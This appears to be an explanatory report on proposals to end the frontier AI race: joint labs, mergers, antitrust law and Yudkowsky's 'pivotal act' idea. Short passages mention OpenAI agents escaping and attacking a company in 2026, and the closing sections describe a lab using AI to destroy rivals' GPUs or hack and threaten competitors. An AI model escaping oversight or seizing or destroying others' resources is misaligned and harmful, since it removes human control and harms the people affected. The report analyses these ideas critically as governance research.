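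Accounts of Altman's talk disagree about Hassabis's job. The News International calls him the chief executive of Google DeepMind, Huxiu calls him its head, and Long correctly calls him its former head. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported on August 5 that he was giving up the post. He became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery business. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the lab and reports to Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive. So by October, Hassabis could argue for a joint institution and advise Google to join one, but he no longer ran the lab that would have to join.

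According to Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI's top table* (2026), Hassabis has used his new freedom to press for independent oversight of the most powerful models. That oversight would come from the standards body he proposed in July, which would leave every lab separate. His note to staff about the change, which Google published with Pichai's as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, also shows how far the company was from pooling anything. Hassabis wrote that it was critical to "collectively get the next steps right", and then that Google had "all the ingredients to lead from here".

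### How CERN works and why AI is different

CERN belongs to its member states. Twelve countries founded it by treaty, and it had 25 members in 2025. Each has one vote on the CERN Council, regardless of how much it contributes. The Council decides most matters by simple majority but aims for consensus. Contributions depend on national income, and the treaty caps a country's share at 25 percent. Germany pays the most, about a fifth of the total.

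Under the treaty, CERN must also have "no concern with work for military requirements" and make its results generally available. In keeping with this, it gave away the software behind the World Wide Web, which a CERN researcher had invented, in 1993. CERN has only about 2,500 staff of its own. Most of the more than 10,000 scientists who use its machines work for universities and institutes elsewhere, so CERN never had to absorb the organizations it serves.

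These arrangements work because discoveries in particle physics, such as the mass of the Higgs boson, have little immediate commercial or military value. But if a joint AI laboratory published its best model, criminals and hostile armies could use it too. The laboratory would have to keep its most important results secret, and its members would then care a great deal about who could see them.

A ban on military work would be hard to keep. When Google bought DeepMind, Hassabis obtained a pledge that the military would never use DeepMind's technology. TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* notes that ten years later the pledge no longer held, and Google was selling AI services, including DeepMind's, to the US and Israeli militaries. Member states would have good reason to doubt a similar promise from an institution whose models could help plan a war.

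Equal votes would be just as difficult. Germany can accept being outvoted on a new particle collider, but the United States would be giving up far more, and it is unlikely to accept the same vote as a country with no frontier lab. Intelsat, the satellite organization that the United States and ten other countries founded in 1964, avoided this problem by linking votes to investment. The American member started with 61 percent of the votes, so the other countries could not outvote it, but they got a share in a working satellite network.

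Frontier AI also takes far more money than CERN, whose members contribute a little over a billion Swiss francs a year. According to Xinzhiyuan, OpenAI was trying to raise about $30 billion in a single funding round in October 2026. That is roughly 20 years of CERN contributions. A joint AI laboratory could earn some of the money by selling access to its models, but its members might then fight over the profits.

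Finally, CERN has never needed to stop anyone from building a rival. Any country may build a larger collider if it can pay for one. In 2024 CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia over the war in Ukraine. Its work continued, and the split posed little danger to anyone. But a country that left a joint AI laboratory on bad terms could take home people who knew how to build the most powerful models.

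### Altman's version

Altman's plan resembles the joint project that he, Brockman and Sutskever mentioned in their 2023 essay. As Xinzhiyuan points out, major governments would lead that project and many existing efforts would join it. In the summaries of the October talk, however, the companies merge and the governments mainly receive models. Nobody has reported who would own the merged entity.

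OpenAI made a related promise even earlier. Its 2018 charter commits it to stop competing with and start assisting another project that comes close to AGI first, if that project shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously. But OpenAI decides whether a project qualifies, and it has never publicly said that one does.

If the companies stayed separate and pooled only their results, which is consistent with Long's summary, each would still have a reason to build the best model first, because that would give it the most influence over the shared entity. The race would end only if they shared the research itself, and probably the chips.

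The entity would have enormous power because, Xinzhiyuan writes, the strongest models would all come from it, and it would decide when to release them, which countries received them and when to halt development. The condition that countries "cooperate" could mean just following safety rules, or it could mean siding with the government of the country where the entity is based. Either way, a country that relied on the models for its hospitals and software would find it hard to defy the entity.

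Huxiu asks who would lead such a body, and whether OpenAI would accept Google in charge. OpenAI probably would not, since its founders set it up in 2015 partly to prevent Google from controlling AGI. OpenAI's board approached Anthropic about a merger in 2023, but the two companies did not merge. Huxiu also argues that a merger would move the struggle for power from the market into the institution rather than end it. People inside one organization can agree to slow down without antitrust law hindering them, but they can also hide their disputes from the public more easily than competing companies can.

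The labs' investors are another obstacle. Xinzhiyuan reported in October that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $2 trillion when it went public, and that OpenAI's was above $1.4 trillion. At those valuations, governments would have to pay more than $3.4 trillion to buy both companies, not counting Google, or else seize them by law. They could instead let investors exchange their shares for a stake in the new institution, but it would then have owners who expected a profit, unlike CERN.

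### Designs for a joint project

The proposal closest to Altman's comes from Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he suggested that many countries and companies pool their resources in a single civilian project, which could have several sites. He was not sure it was the right plan overall.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a stricter institution. Countries would create the consortium by treaty, and only it could train models with more than a certain amount of compute. The paper suggested a limit of 10^24 operations, the same as in the later draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Training runs above a lower threshold would trigger audits and reports to national authorities. Cloud computing companies would block forbidden runs, and member countries would track AI chips and refuse to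 export them to non-members.

The consortium would begin with models about as capable as existing ones, which in 2023 meant GPT-4, and try to prove them safe. It would build more capable models slowly, and only after that proof succeeded. If it could not prove a model safe, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. A company that did this while its rivals kept going would fall behind, so the approach depends on the ban outside the consortium. Hausenloy and colleagues do not address whether a ban is politically feasible, beyond suggesting that the United States and a few other countries could start with national bans and turn them into a treaty.

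Every member would share the benefits, starting with scientific advances such as new medicines, because sharing a discovery with one more country would cost almost nothing. Access to the research itself would be much more restricted. Hausenloy and colleagues want a site with no internet connection in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore, with staff who work in separate compartments and face prison if they reveal secrets. The proposal doesn't set out how members would vote.

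A companion proposal, *Taking control* (2023), argues that the consortium would give the world democratic oversight of AGI. So much secrecy would make such oversight difficult. In 2026 the public learned about the escapes of OpenAI's agents through OpenAI's disclosures, outside investigators, and the company the agents had attacked. Voters would find it much harder to judge an institution that was the only one of its kind and could imprison staff who talked.

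In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) starts from existing companies. In his model, one or more corporations build AGI, and people and governments worldwide buy their shares. The host country, presumably the United States, regulates the corporations and can stop them from training or releasing a dangerous model. In return, it promises not to nationalize them or force out foreign shareholders.

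As an illustration, Bostrom describes shares with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares, while the others might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. No country's investors could own more than, say, 20 percent. Some data centers would be abroad, so that other governments could seize them as a last resort if the United States broke its promises.

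Bostrom leaves open whether there would be one corporation or several. If there were one, governments could help it get far ahead by restricting its competitors' access to advanced chips, and an exemption from antitrust enforcement could let it buy those competitors. This is uncomfortably close to the path Altman called terrible, although the winner would have public shareholders and a government's approval.

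| Design | Who owns it | Who decides | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Member states | A council with one vote per state | Everyone |
| Altman's version | Not publicly known | The merged entity, under unknown leadership | Cooperating countries |
| Multinational AGI Consortium | Countries that join the treaty | Member states, by rules not yet written | Member states, after safety checks |
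| Open Global Investment, one company | Shareholders around the world | Shareholders and the host government | Customers, unless the host government restricts sales |

Bostrom argues that selling shares, though it may seem unfair, would divide control of AGI more fairly than a national project would. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 if one person has everything. Americans are 4.2 percent of the world's population. If they shared a national project equally and everyone else got nothing, the coefficient would be about 0.96 (1 − 0.042). He estimates that the coefficient for worldwide share ownership is 0.90 to 0.92.

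The difference is small, and it counts against a national project but not an international one. If a treaty covered half of the world's population and divided the benefits equally among them, the coefficient would be 0.5. Bostrom accepts that such a project could be more inclusive, but he objects that powerful countries and investors would have little reason to adopt it, that it would take too long to set up, and that an organization with staff from nearly 200 countries would struggle to keep secrets. His model is easier to achieve because it changes less, which also means it would do less to stop a race.

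### One project or several

The main argument for a single project is that it would have no competitors. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a simple model of competition between labs in 2016. Each lab has some capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a lab down, so the lab with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and the chance that its AI causes a disaster is 1 − *s*.

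Suppose two labs have capabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, both know it, and each considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster. The weaker lab ignores safety completely and scores 0.5. To stay ahead, the stronger lab has to keep its safety level just under 0.1, which leaves a 90 percent chance of disaster. A lab without a rival could choose full safety and reduce that chance to zero.

In the model, a lab knows how to make its AI safe and lacks only the time. OpenAI's record in 2026 gives little reason to believe that, but more time would still help. A single institution could pay for monitoring as costly as OpenAI's without falling behind a competitor. It could also put researchers from all the labs on the same safety problems, whereas today they often repeat each other's work in secret.

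Those gains depend on whom the project includes. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, compared one Western AGI project with several in 2024. A single project would end racing among Western companies, but it might intensify the race with China by alarming it. They were unsure whether a single project would reduce racing overall or be more secure. They were much surer that it would concentrate power, and they leaned against centralizing mainly for that reason. They thought it more useful to improve whichever arrangement emerged.

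Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has warned that power could become very concentrated even without a merger. He told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, about ten minds would "get to decide almost everything". Merging the companies could reduce that number to one. Several AIs with different flaws might expose each other's mistakes, although they could also fail in the same way.

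Government ownership would not guarantee democratic control either. Bostrom notes that only a handful of members of Congress knew about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and that Harry Truman learned of it only after he became president. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the same project, which employed about 130,000 people, as proof that large secrets can stay secret. But spies passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which copied it for its first test in 1949.

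Putting all the best research in one place could make theft worse, because a single successful break-in would expose all of it. But the separate labs may not be protecting it now. Security experts at major AI companies have told Kokotajlo that China has probably already penetrated their systems and could take whatever it wanted. One well-guarded site might be safer than several poorly guarded ones if governments spent as much on protecting it as they would on protecting a weapons program. Governments could also help each lab improve its security without merging the labs.

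If the institution overlooked a flaw in how it trained its models, the flaw would likewise spread to every country it supplied, and no other lab would have a comparable model to check against. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. As a compromise, they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories that choose their own research, though this would somewhat weaken security and control.

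The biggest problem with Altman's version is the countries it leaves out. The rule that rewards countries for cooperating also gives the others a reason to build their own models. China already has strong labs and is developing its own chips. Bostrom expects rivals like China to continue their own projects even if they own shares in the American one, unless they come to believe that racing is extremely dangerous for everyone. A merger of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would also leave out Meta and xAI, and anyone could keep improving open-weight models.

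If the merged institution slowed down for safety, outsiders could overtake it, so it would face the same pressure that the separate labs face now. To slow down without that risk, it would need a way to find and stop large training runs elsewhere. Hassabis's 2025 plan included an agency to monitor other projects for this purpose, which suggests that the "Demis plan" would need something like the inspectors from Altman's first path before it could end the race.

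## Earlier attempts to combine rival labs, and antitrust law

A merger of the leading labs would require at least two of them to stop competing for the sake of safety. OpenAI promised in 2018 to do that under certain conditions, and in 2023 its board discussed a merger with Anthropic.

### The 2018 promise to help a rival

OpenAI promised in its charter that if a project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" late in the development of AGI. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

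The idea seems to have come from Amodei, who now runs OpenAI's main rival. According to Tech Brew's summary of an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation, Amodei's notes show that he argued for a "merge and assist" clause while he worked at OpenAI. The clause was his top safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019, but as the deal closed, he found out that it gave Microsoft a veto over any such merger. The notes give only Amodei's side, but if they are accurate, Microsoft could block OpenAI from merging with a safer rival little more than a year after OpenAI made the promise.

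It is unclear whether the promise still holds. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the clause in 2023 as one of the ways the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. On April 26, 2026, Altman (2026) set out five principles in *Our principles*, none of which includes the clause. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. But the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, and the company does not appear to have announced that it was withdrawing the clause. Altman promised to be open about when and why the new principles change, but he did not mention the old pledge.

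Altman wrote that he expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That could include a temporary joint project, but it does not commit OpenAI to letting anyone else reach AGI first. In a blog post the same month, he compared AGI to a "ring of power" and said the answer was for nobody to have the ring. On that view, helping a competitor reach AGI would be a mistake no matter how careful the competitor was.

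The clause, which OpenAI has never publicly invoked, suits a race with a clear leader. In a close race, each lab can believe it will finish first, so the condition that someone else is ahead is never met. OpenAI's leaders would also have to vouch for a rival's values. Herbst (2026), in *The Clause That Can’t Fire*, argues that the labs race mainly because their chief executives distrust each other and each "thinks he's the safe pair of hands". It is hard to imagine Altman vouching for Anthropic as the safer project after a talk in which some of his staff heard a dig at it.

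No one outside OpenAI is in a good position to enforce the promise either. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the company and is supposed to put its mission ahead of profit. But in October 2026, *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of OpenAI, listed nine of the foundation's 11 directors as also sitting on the company's board. Those nine would have to decide whether to give up a business whose value they are also responsible for.

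### The merger talks of November 2023

OpenAI's board fired Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Over the following days, the board approached Amodei about taking Altman's job and possibly merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Amodei declined both, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (2023), which cited two people briefed on the matter.

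Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had wanted Altman removed, later gave a fuller account under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he says the proposal came on the Saturday or Sunday after the firing and would have had Anthropic merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Helen Toner, another director, told the board about it on a call, and the directors then spoke with Dario Amodei, Anthropic president Daniela Amodei, and at least one other person from the company.

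Sutskever remembered Anthropic's leaders being excited and also raising practical problems. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, while the other directors were much more supportive. The talks lasted "extremely briefly" and ended because of those problems, though he did not know what they were. Marketing AI Institute suggested that the problems involved the companies' complicated agreements with investors, which is a plausible guess.

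Sutskever also did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first contact. He recalled her as the most supportive director, but she publicly disputed his account of her role after the transcript came out. She testified in 2026, when Musk's case went to trial and a jury sided with OpenAI. AIChief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger During "The Blip"* quotes her as calling Amodei's appointment "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". According to Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, OpenAI's executives were threatening to resign, and Mira Murati, the technology chief the board had made interim chief executive, no longer wanted the job. Both sites summarized other outlets' coverage, but their accounts are consistent with Sutskever's.

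The directors were therefore looking for someone to run OpenAI in an emergency, and there is little sign that they wanted a merger to end a race. Google was not part of the discussion. Still, the circumstances favored a merger in ways they no longer do. The board had already removed the chief executive, and as a nonprofit board it had no legal duty to maximize investors' returns. OpenAI was also much smaller, and a share sale then under way valued it at about $86 billion.

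The board lacked the support of OpenAI's staff. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman came back, and he returned within five days. If Amodei had accepted the merger, he might have acquired a company with very few researchers left.

### Valuations, shareholders and partners in late 2026

OpenAI was valued at more than $1.4 trillion in October 2026, over 16 times its 2023 valuation, and Anthropic was aiming to go public at $2 trillion. To merge, the companies would have to agree on how much of the merged company each side's investors should own. At those valuations, Anthropic's investors would get about 59 percent (2 ÷ 3.4), which OpenAI's investors would surely dispute.

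OpenAI and Anthropic disagree on how to count revenue. Xinzhiyuan reported that OpenAI accuses Anthropic of inflating its figures by recording the full value of contracts that cloud companies sell on its behalf, while OpenAI records only its own share. Anthropic replied that it follows generally accepted accounting rules. OpenAI was also hurrying to finish its funding round before Anthropic's listing, which investors saw as an attempt to secure money that might otherwise go to Anthropic.

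Xinzhiyuan, citing Reuters, reported that Anthropic expected to list in mid-November. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reported that it had not yet listed on November 18. OpenAI filed confidentially in June, but when Altman was asked in July whether it would go public in 2026, he said "I don't know", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). A stock market price would help settle what each company is worth, but a listed company also has many more shareholders, who can vote against a merger or sue over its terms.

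Shareholders could not automatically block a merger because it would reduce profits. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance investors' interests against a stated public purpose. Directors could argue that a merger served that purpose even if it cost investors money. Alphabet, Google's parent, is an ordinary corporation, so its directors would find it harder to justify handing over the models that much of Google's business now depends on.

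The labs' partners would also want a say. At the Musk trial, witnesses described Microsoft's right to take part in "major decisions" that affect how OpenAI commercializes its technology, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9 Microsoft, OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026). Microsoft's early agreements gave it no rights to technology that OpenAI developed after reaching AGI. A restructuring in 2025 added those rights and removed the cap on Microsoft's returns. Microsoft now has much more to lose if OpenAI hands its work to someone else just before AGI, when the charter clause was supposed to apply. Even before the restructuring, a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a $92 billion return on $13 billion invested in OpenAI, GeekWire reported from the trial. It is unclear whether the veto that Amodei discovered survived the restructuring.

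Microsoft and Nvidia are both investors in OpenAI, and in November 2025 they said they would also invest in Anthropic, with up to $5 billion from Microsoft and up to $10 billion from Nvidia. Google owns part of Anthropic while competing with it. An investor in both sides of a merger has less reason to fear that one side will get the better deal. But these companies also sell chips or computing power to the labs, and they would probably prefer several labs bidding against each other to one that could dictate prices.

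Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blamed the split between OpenAI and Anthropic for a race toward ever more powerful models. A merger might remove that cause, but the same split would make it harder for the companies' leaders to negotiate one. After Altman's talk, he and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, that commercial competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". That is hard to reconcile with pushing for a merger, although they did not rule one out.

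### How antitrust law treats mergers and slowdowns

The two federal laws that would matter most are the Clayton Act of 1914, which forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue to block a merger, and customers harmed by an illegal agreement can sue for three times their losses.

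To judge how concentrated a market is, the two agencies square each company's percentage share and add up the results. Under guidelines they issued in 2023, they presume that a merger is illegal if it leaves the total above 1,800 and has raised it by more than 100. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had 35, 30 and 20 percent of the market for frontier models, and three other companies had 5 percent each:

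before the merger: 35² + 30² + 20² + 3 × 5² = 2,600

after the merger: 85² + 3 × 5² = 7,300

The increase is 47 times the threshold. The labs could argue that the market is larger because customers can also choose Chinese or open-weight models, but it would have to be very large for them to avoid the presumption. Even if each lab had only 15 percent of sales, combining them would raise the total by 1,350 and give them a 45 percent share.

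Companies can try to rebut the presumption, for instance by proving that customers would benefit. The labs would most naturally argue that competition makes AI dangerous, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978. An association of engineers had barred its members from bidding against each other on price because, it said, cheap engineering could kill people. The Court held that an association cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. A court might be more sympathetic if the danger were a global catastrophe, but the labs could not count on that.

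Antitrust law would be more lenient if the labs stayed separate and pooled their research. Since 1984 Congress has required courts to weigh the benefits of a joint research venture against its harms, and companies that register one risk paying only a plaintiff's actual losses instead of triple that amount. But this protection generally does not cover a rule that stops members from doing other research of their own. The race would continue unless the labs stopped that separate research, so the part of the "Demis plan" that matters most for safety has the least legal protection.

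An agreement to slow down can be illegal even if it doesn't involve prices. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting guilt. A judge might view an agreement between AI labs differently because they would be holding back a technology they consider dangerous rather than one that protects people, but they would still be competitors agreeing on how fast to innovate.

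The charter clause has the same problem. OpenAI may stop competing on its own, but the clause provides for agreements with the project it would assist, and an agreement between rivals not to compete is close to a textbook antitrust violation. This was hardly an issue in 2018, when OpenAI was a nonprofit with little to sell.

| What the labs might do | Likely treatment under US antitrust law |
|---|---|
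| One lab pauses by its own decision | Legal |
| Several labs ask Congress to impose a slowdown | Generally protected, even if they ask together |
| Labs share safety tests and incident reports | Usually legal if they keep prices and product plans out of it |
| Labs pool some research but also keep their own | A court weighs benefits against harms |
| Labs agree to delay models or limit their abilities | High risk |
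| The leading labs merge | Presumed illegal |

Companies can also combine their interests gradually. The Nation's *The Antitrust Lessons of the OpenAI Saga* argued that Microsoft used restrictive contracts and its hold on computing infrastructure to gain power over OpenAI without many of the legal consequences of a formal takeover. Labs that compete directly would have less room to do this, because the Sherman Act applies to their contracts whether or not they merge.

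### The subscribers' lawsuit and the request for a waiver

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) in federal court in Northern California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

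The complaint focuses on September 12, when Amodei published his essay urging the industry to slow down together and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed. It also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several labs described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The subscribers object to companies agreeing on the pace among themselves, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

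The suit looks weak on the evidence so far. Public enthusiasm for an essay is not obviously an agreement, and since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to allege more than similar behavior by companies. The July statement was largely a request to the government, and the law generally protects such requests. OpenAI's August pause came before Amodei's essay, and its September pause followed an escape by one of its own agents. The subscribers would also have to show how much better their chatbots would otherwise have been. But a public agreement can still be illegal, and internal messages might reveal firmer commitments than the public posts did. The court does not appear to have ruled on any of this by early December 2026.

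Amodei had anticipated the legal problem in his essay, writing that the government did not need to take part in the labs' talks but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI welcomed a federal framework but could start the work before Congress passed a law or anyone granted an exemption.

Each is right about a different kind of work. The labs can probably compare safety tests and report incidents to each other under existing law, as Altman implied. Agreeing on a date for the next training run, or on the limits to superintelligence that he and Brockman proposed in November, would be much riskier. Labs could also use the wait for an exemption as an excuse to do nothing, though their lawyers may see the risk differently now that customers have sued.

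A waiver from the administration might not help as much as Amodei hoped. The Justice Department can tell companies that it does not intend to challenge a plan, but customers can still sue. The Defense Production Act offers more protection, because it lets the President sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defense and gives companies that follow them a defense against antitrust suits. But Trump would have to support such an agreement, and in September he dismissed efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

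Congress could pass a broader exemption, but Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who often criticizes technology companies, said there was "no world" in which he would support one for such powerful companies. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, polled antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most also opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. With guidance, the labs would at least know which safety conversations the government considers harmless. Regulators could issue it fairly quickly because FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson also helps lead Trump's AI task force.

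### A merger ordered by the government

If Congress ordered the labs to merge, it could exempt them from antitrust law in the same statute. Directors would no longer have to persuade shareholders to support a merger, and a hostile chief executive could not simply refuse, as Amodei did in 2023. The President probably could not give such an order alone. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that Harry Truman had no authority to seize steel mills during the Korean War without Congress's approval.

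The government would still have to pay, because the Constitution requires fair compensation when it takes private property. If it took over OpenAI and Anthropic, it might owe their investors trillions of dollars. A smaller stake would be cheaper but would give the government much less control. In the summer of 2026 there were reports that OpenAI had offered the government 5 percent of the company, though Altman said they contained "a lot of inaccuracies", according to Fortune.

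The United States has pushed rival companies to cooperate before without merging them. The Wright and Curtiss companies fought for years over aircraft patents, which held back American aviation. When the country entered the First World War in 1917, the government pressed the manufacturers to put their patents into a common pool that any member could use for a fee. The pool lasted until 1975, after the Justice Department had sued to end it. This arrangement is closer to shared research than to a single lab. It was also easier than an AI equivalent would be, because patents are already public and the government, which was buying most of the planes, wanted to speed up production. AI labs would have to reveal secrets, and the purpose would be to slow everyone down.

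An American statute would not bind competition authorities in the European Union or the United Kingdom, which could still investigate a merger that affected their markets. Foreign governments might also see the merged lab as an American national project and trust it less than one that companies had formed by choice. Congress could not order the researchers to stay. California does not enforce contracts that forbid employees to join or start a competitor, so people who disliked the merged lab could leave and found another, as Anthropic's founders did.

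## The "Eliezer plan" and what Yudkowsky wrote about burning GPUs

A merged lab could still face new competitors, since anyone who left it could start another. In what Altman called the "Eliezer plan", the winner avoids this problem by making sure nobody else has the chips to compete. The name refers to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2022 gave burning every GPU in the world as an example of what it might take to stop others from building dangerous AI. He wrote at the time that he did not advocate it, and he now campaigns for governments to halt the race before anyone wins.

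### Why the first builder would have to stop everyone else

Yudkowsky has written about superintelligence since the 1990s. In 2000 he helped found the organization that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), originally to build superintelligence quickly. Within a few years he concluded that an AI much more capable than people would probably kill them unless its makers first learned to align it. He worked on alignment for most of the next two decades, and by 2022 he expected the world to fail at it. That June he published *AGI Ruin*, a list of more than 40 reasons why.

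Yudkowsky would settle for an AI that could do something decisive and had less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought researchers could manage that if they had a hundred years and unlimited attempts. But an AI powerful enough to kill everyone has to be safe the first time, because nobody would survive to correct a mistake.

Yudkowsky also guessed that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well, because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. By one estimate, the compute needed for a given AI ability falls by two-thirds each year, so a newcomer would need a ninth of the first developer's compute after two years and less than half a percent after five. He argued that an agreement among the big labs would therefore only postpone the danger unless progress in both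 computer hardware and software stopped worldwide.

Yudkowsky argued that the first developer could not solve the problem by keeping its own AI weak. A sponge is very safe, he wrote, but building one would not stop Facebook's AI lab from destroying the world six months later. He concluded that the first developer would have to align a powerful AI well enough to carry out a "pivotal act", a single large action that prevents everyone else from building a dangerous AI.

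### Burning GPUs as a measure of power

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act was "burn all GPUs". He used it to test other people's alignment ideas, by asking whether each idea would work on an AI that could shut down every GPU in the world. He wrote that many failed because they applied only to an AI too weak to do this, or because an AI strong enough to do it would not be easy to align.

Yudkowsky denied that there was an easier option. He reasoned that an AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to stop determined developers, and that people could probably already do anything it could do to stop them. He gave the example of having GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, post well-informed arguments on Twitter to improve public debate. That might be worthwhile, but it would not keep another lab from finishing its AI.

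The Stuxnet attack suggests that destroying all GPUs would take extraordinary power. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts believe the United States and Israel built, damaged Iran's centrifuges at Natanz around 2009. Its designers knew exactly which machines they were attacking, yet they destroyed only about a tenth of them. GPUs are in millions of computers around the world, some of them offline, and others sit unused in warehouses where no worm could reach them. Yudkowsky therefore imagined an AI that designed microscopic machines to find and physically destroy the chips.

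The developer could not rehearse such an operation either, because people would notice the failed attempts. It would have to train the AI under safe conditions and trust it to behave well under very different ones. Yudkowsky compared running an AI like this to running a nuclear core, which stays safe only if its operators maintain it properly.

He gave two reasons for not advocating the plan. Machines searching for GPUs worldwide would face an extremely complicated environment, which would make them needlessly hard to align. He also considered the example a "mild overestimate" of the power a developer would need, so a somewhat smaller act should be enough.

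But Yudkowsky's denial was narrow. He admitted that if burning all GPUs were the smallest act that would work, it would be the correct answer. He also wrote that every pivotal act he knew of was outside the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable, and that he had chosen this example so he could honestly say he did not propose it. So in 2022 he did believe that the first developer of powerful AI should use it to stop all the others, though he didn't say how.

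### How Altman's version differs

The table compares Yudkowsky's example with the "Eliezer plan" as the summaries of Altman's talk describe it.

| | Yudkowsky's example, 2022 | The "Eliezer plan", 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The first developer whose AI is both powerful and aligned | The first company to reach RSI |
| Means | Microscopic machines | Wealth |
| Chips affected | All GPUs | Everyone else's GPUs |
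| Purpose | To keep anyone from building an AI that kills everyone | Unclear |
| Result | Nobody can build a dangerous AI, at least for some time | One company controls advanced AI |
| Speaker's verdict | A measure of the power needed, not a recommendation | "Terrible" |

Xinzhiyuan noticed that the plan had changed from using machines to using money. This makes it sound more realistic, since a company could become extremely rich long before its AI could design microscopic robots. Buying chips is also legal, unlike burning them, although a purchase that shut out every competitor might violate antitrust law.

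The change from "all" to "everyone else's" matters more. If all GPUs burned, the developer would lose its own too, and nobody could train frontier models until factories replaced the chips. The developer would have a monopoly if only its competitors lost theirs. Altman objected to that monopoly, but Yudkowsky's example does not require one.

Nothing in the summaries suggests that Altman mentioned alignment in connection with this path. Yudkowsky considers alignment the main obstacle. He thinks a company that reached RSI without solving it would not benefit from its monopoly, because its AI would kill everyone, including the company's owners.

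The summaries also omit the company's purpose. The Information describes all three paths as proposals for developing AI safely, so Altman may have had in mind a company that disables its rivals because it thinks they are reckless. The purpose matters because "pivotal act" was supposed to cover only good actions, which would exclude a company that took away its rivals' chips just to get richer. In the online discussion *Launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth*, a participant said he had checked with Yudkowsky and then edited the definition so that the term meant "a good gameboard-flipping action".

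The "Eliezer plan" label is partly fair. Yudkowsky popularized the idea that the first developer of powerful AI should stop the others, and the image of destroyed GPUs comes from him. But he did not propose that a company use its profits to corner the supply of chips, and by 2026 he had been publicly advocating a different approach for more than three years.

### Critch's objection to pivotal acts

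Other people did want an AI lab to do something close to what Altman described. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who once worked at MIRI, wrote in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (April 2022) that he had met at least a dozen people who seriously thought AI labs should shut down their rivals by force, and others who joked about it. He had often heard people say that a lab should "just melt all the chip fabs", the factories that make chips, as soon as it had AGI. His essay came out two months before *AGI Ruin*, so he was answering an argument that was already circulating.

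Critch wrote that a lab might do it by hacking into competitors' systems and destroying their data, sending tiny robots to destroy their hardware, using AI to run media campaigns that get them shut down by law, or threatening them. His list doesn't include buying up chips, which wouldn't count as force under his definition. That definition covers violating private property or the norms of public communication, or threatening to. But much of his objection also applies to buying up chips.

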